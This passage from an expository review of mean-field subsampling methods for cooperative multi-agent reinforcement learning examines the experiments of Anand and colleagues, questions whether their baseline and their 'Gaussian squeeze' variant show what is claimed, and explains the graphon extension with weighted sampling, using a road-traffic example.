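Two extensions bring back exponential growth in $k$. A version that learns from historical data instead of a simulator needs a number of steps proportional to $|S_g||A_g|Z^k$, and the policy that produced the data must have had some chance of taking every joint action. A version for continuous states assumes each robot's transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The features for $k$ robots are products of the individual ones, so there can be up to $d^k$ of them.

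### The experiments

Anand and colleagues test the method on two simulated tasks, both with $m=20$ draws per update, and plot the results. In "constrained exploration", a coordinator and eight local agents move on a six-by-six grid. The coordinator is rewarded for moving up and down the grid, and the agents for staying close to the coordinator. The reward rose steadily as $k$ increased towards 8, but with smaller $k$ it was only slightly below the $k=8$ baseline.

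The baseline seems too large for the machine used. Each agent has 36 positions and 4 actions, so a table for all eight would need about $3\times10^{19}$ entries, or $8\times10^{14}$ with histograms. The experiments ran on a machine with 12 GB of memory, which holds a few billion numbers. The runs with large $k$ must have used some shortcut that the description leaves out.

The second task, the "Gaussian squeeze", comes from earlier work on mean-field learning. Each of $n$ agents picks a number, and the team earns $x e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $x$ is the total, so the agents must coordinate to bring the total near the target $\mu$. Anand and colleagues ran it with 8 agents to measure learning time and with 50 agents to measure reward. Learning was far faster with small samples, but the reward rose with $k$.

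However, the version they simulated is a different game. Each agent has a level from 1 to 4 and picks a number from 0 to 4. Its level falls by one if it is above the team's average (rounded up), and then rises by one with a fixed probability. The agent gets a larger reward for being at a high level close to that average, minus the larger of its level and its number. The coordinator has only one action, so it has no decisions to make. Always picking 0 is optimal, because an agent's number affects nobody's next level and picking 0 never lowers its reward more than picking another number would. Agents can follow this policy without observing anyone else.

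The game needs no coordination, so better coordination can't explain why reward rises with $k$. The coordinator's level also depends on the agents' levels, which the theorem doesn't allow. The timing results are still meaningful because they depend on the size of the table, not the game.

### When some neighbours matter more than others

In the warehouse, every robot counts equally, but a car's progress in traffic depends mainly on the cars nearby, so a random sample of all the cars on a road would consist mostly of irrelevant ones. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann et al., 2026) extends the method to interactions of unequal strength. Its model has no coordinator. Each agent has a position between 0 and 1, and a function $W(x,y)$, called a graphon, gives the strength of the interaction between agents at positions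 $x$ and $y$. An agent's next state and reward depend on its own state and action and on a histogram of the other agents' states, in which each of them is weighted in proportion to the strength of its interaction with that agent.

Each agent estimates its own weighted histogram by sampling $\kappa$ other agents with probabilities proportional to these weights. Agents with larger weights are sampled more often, so the unweighted histogram of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the weighted one. Its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt\kappa$ however uneven the weights are.

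Suppose 1,000 cars are spread evenly along a road and $W(x,y)=e^{-20|x-y|}$. For a car in the middle, the 70 nearest cars carry half the total weight. A uniform sample of 35 cars contains two or three of these 70, while a sample drawn in proportion to $W$ contains about 17. A uniform sample whose counts are reweighted afterwards would need to be about five times as large to be as accurate as the weighted sample.

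Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues state a gap of order $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, up to logarithms, from the best policy of the graphon model, using a table whose size grows as $\kappa^{|S||A|}$. A finite team adds a further error, which earlier work on such systems put at order $1/\sqrt n$. In their simulation of a warehouse with uneven interactions, the average return rose steadily with $\kappa$ and approached that of the method that uses the whole population.

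Their model drops SUBSAMPLE-MFQ's assumption that agents move without reacting to each other. That assumption suits warehouse robots, and it stops differences between a sample and the fleet from growing from step to step, but cars react to the traffic around them. If $W$ is the same for all pairs, the model includes populations in which a tiny imbalance grows until most agents are on one side, like the game in which a million players end up together after nine rounds. A rate of $1/\sqrt\kappa$ can't hold for all such systems, so the result depends on a limit to how strongly agents respond to their neighbours.
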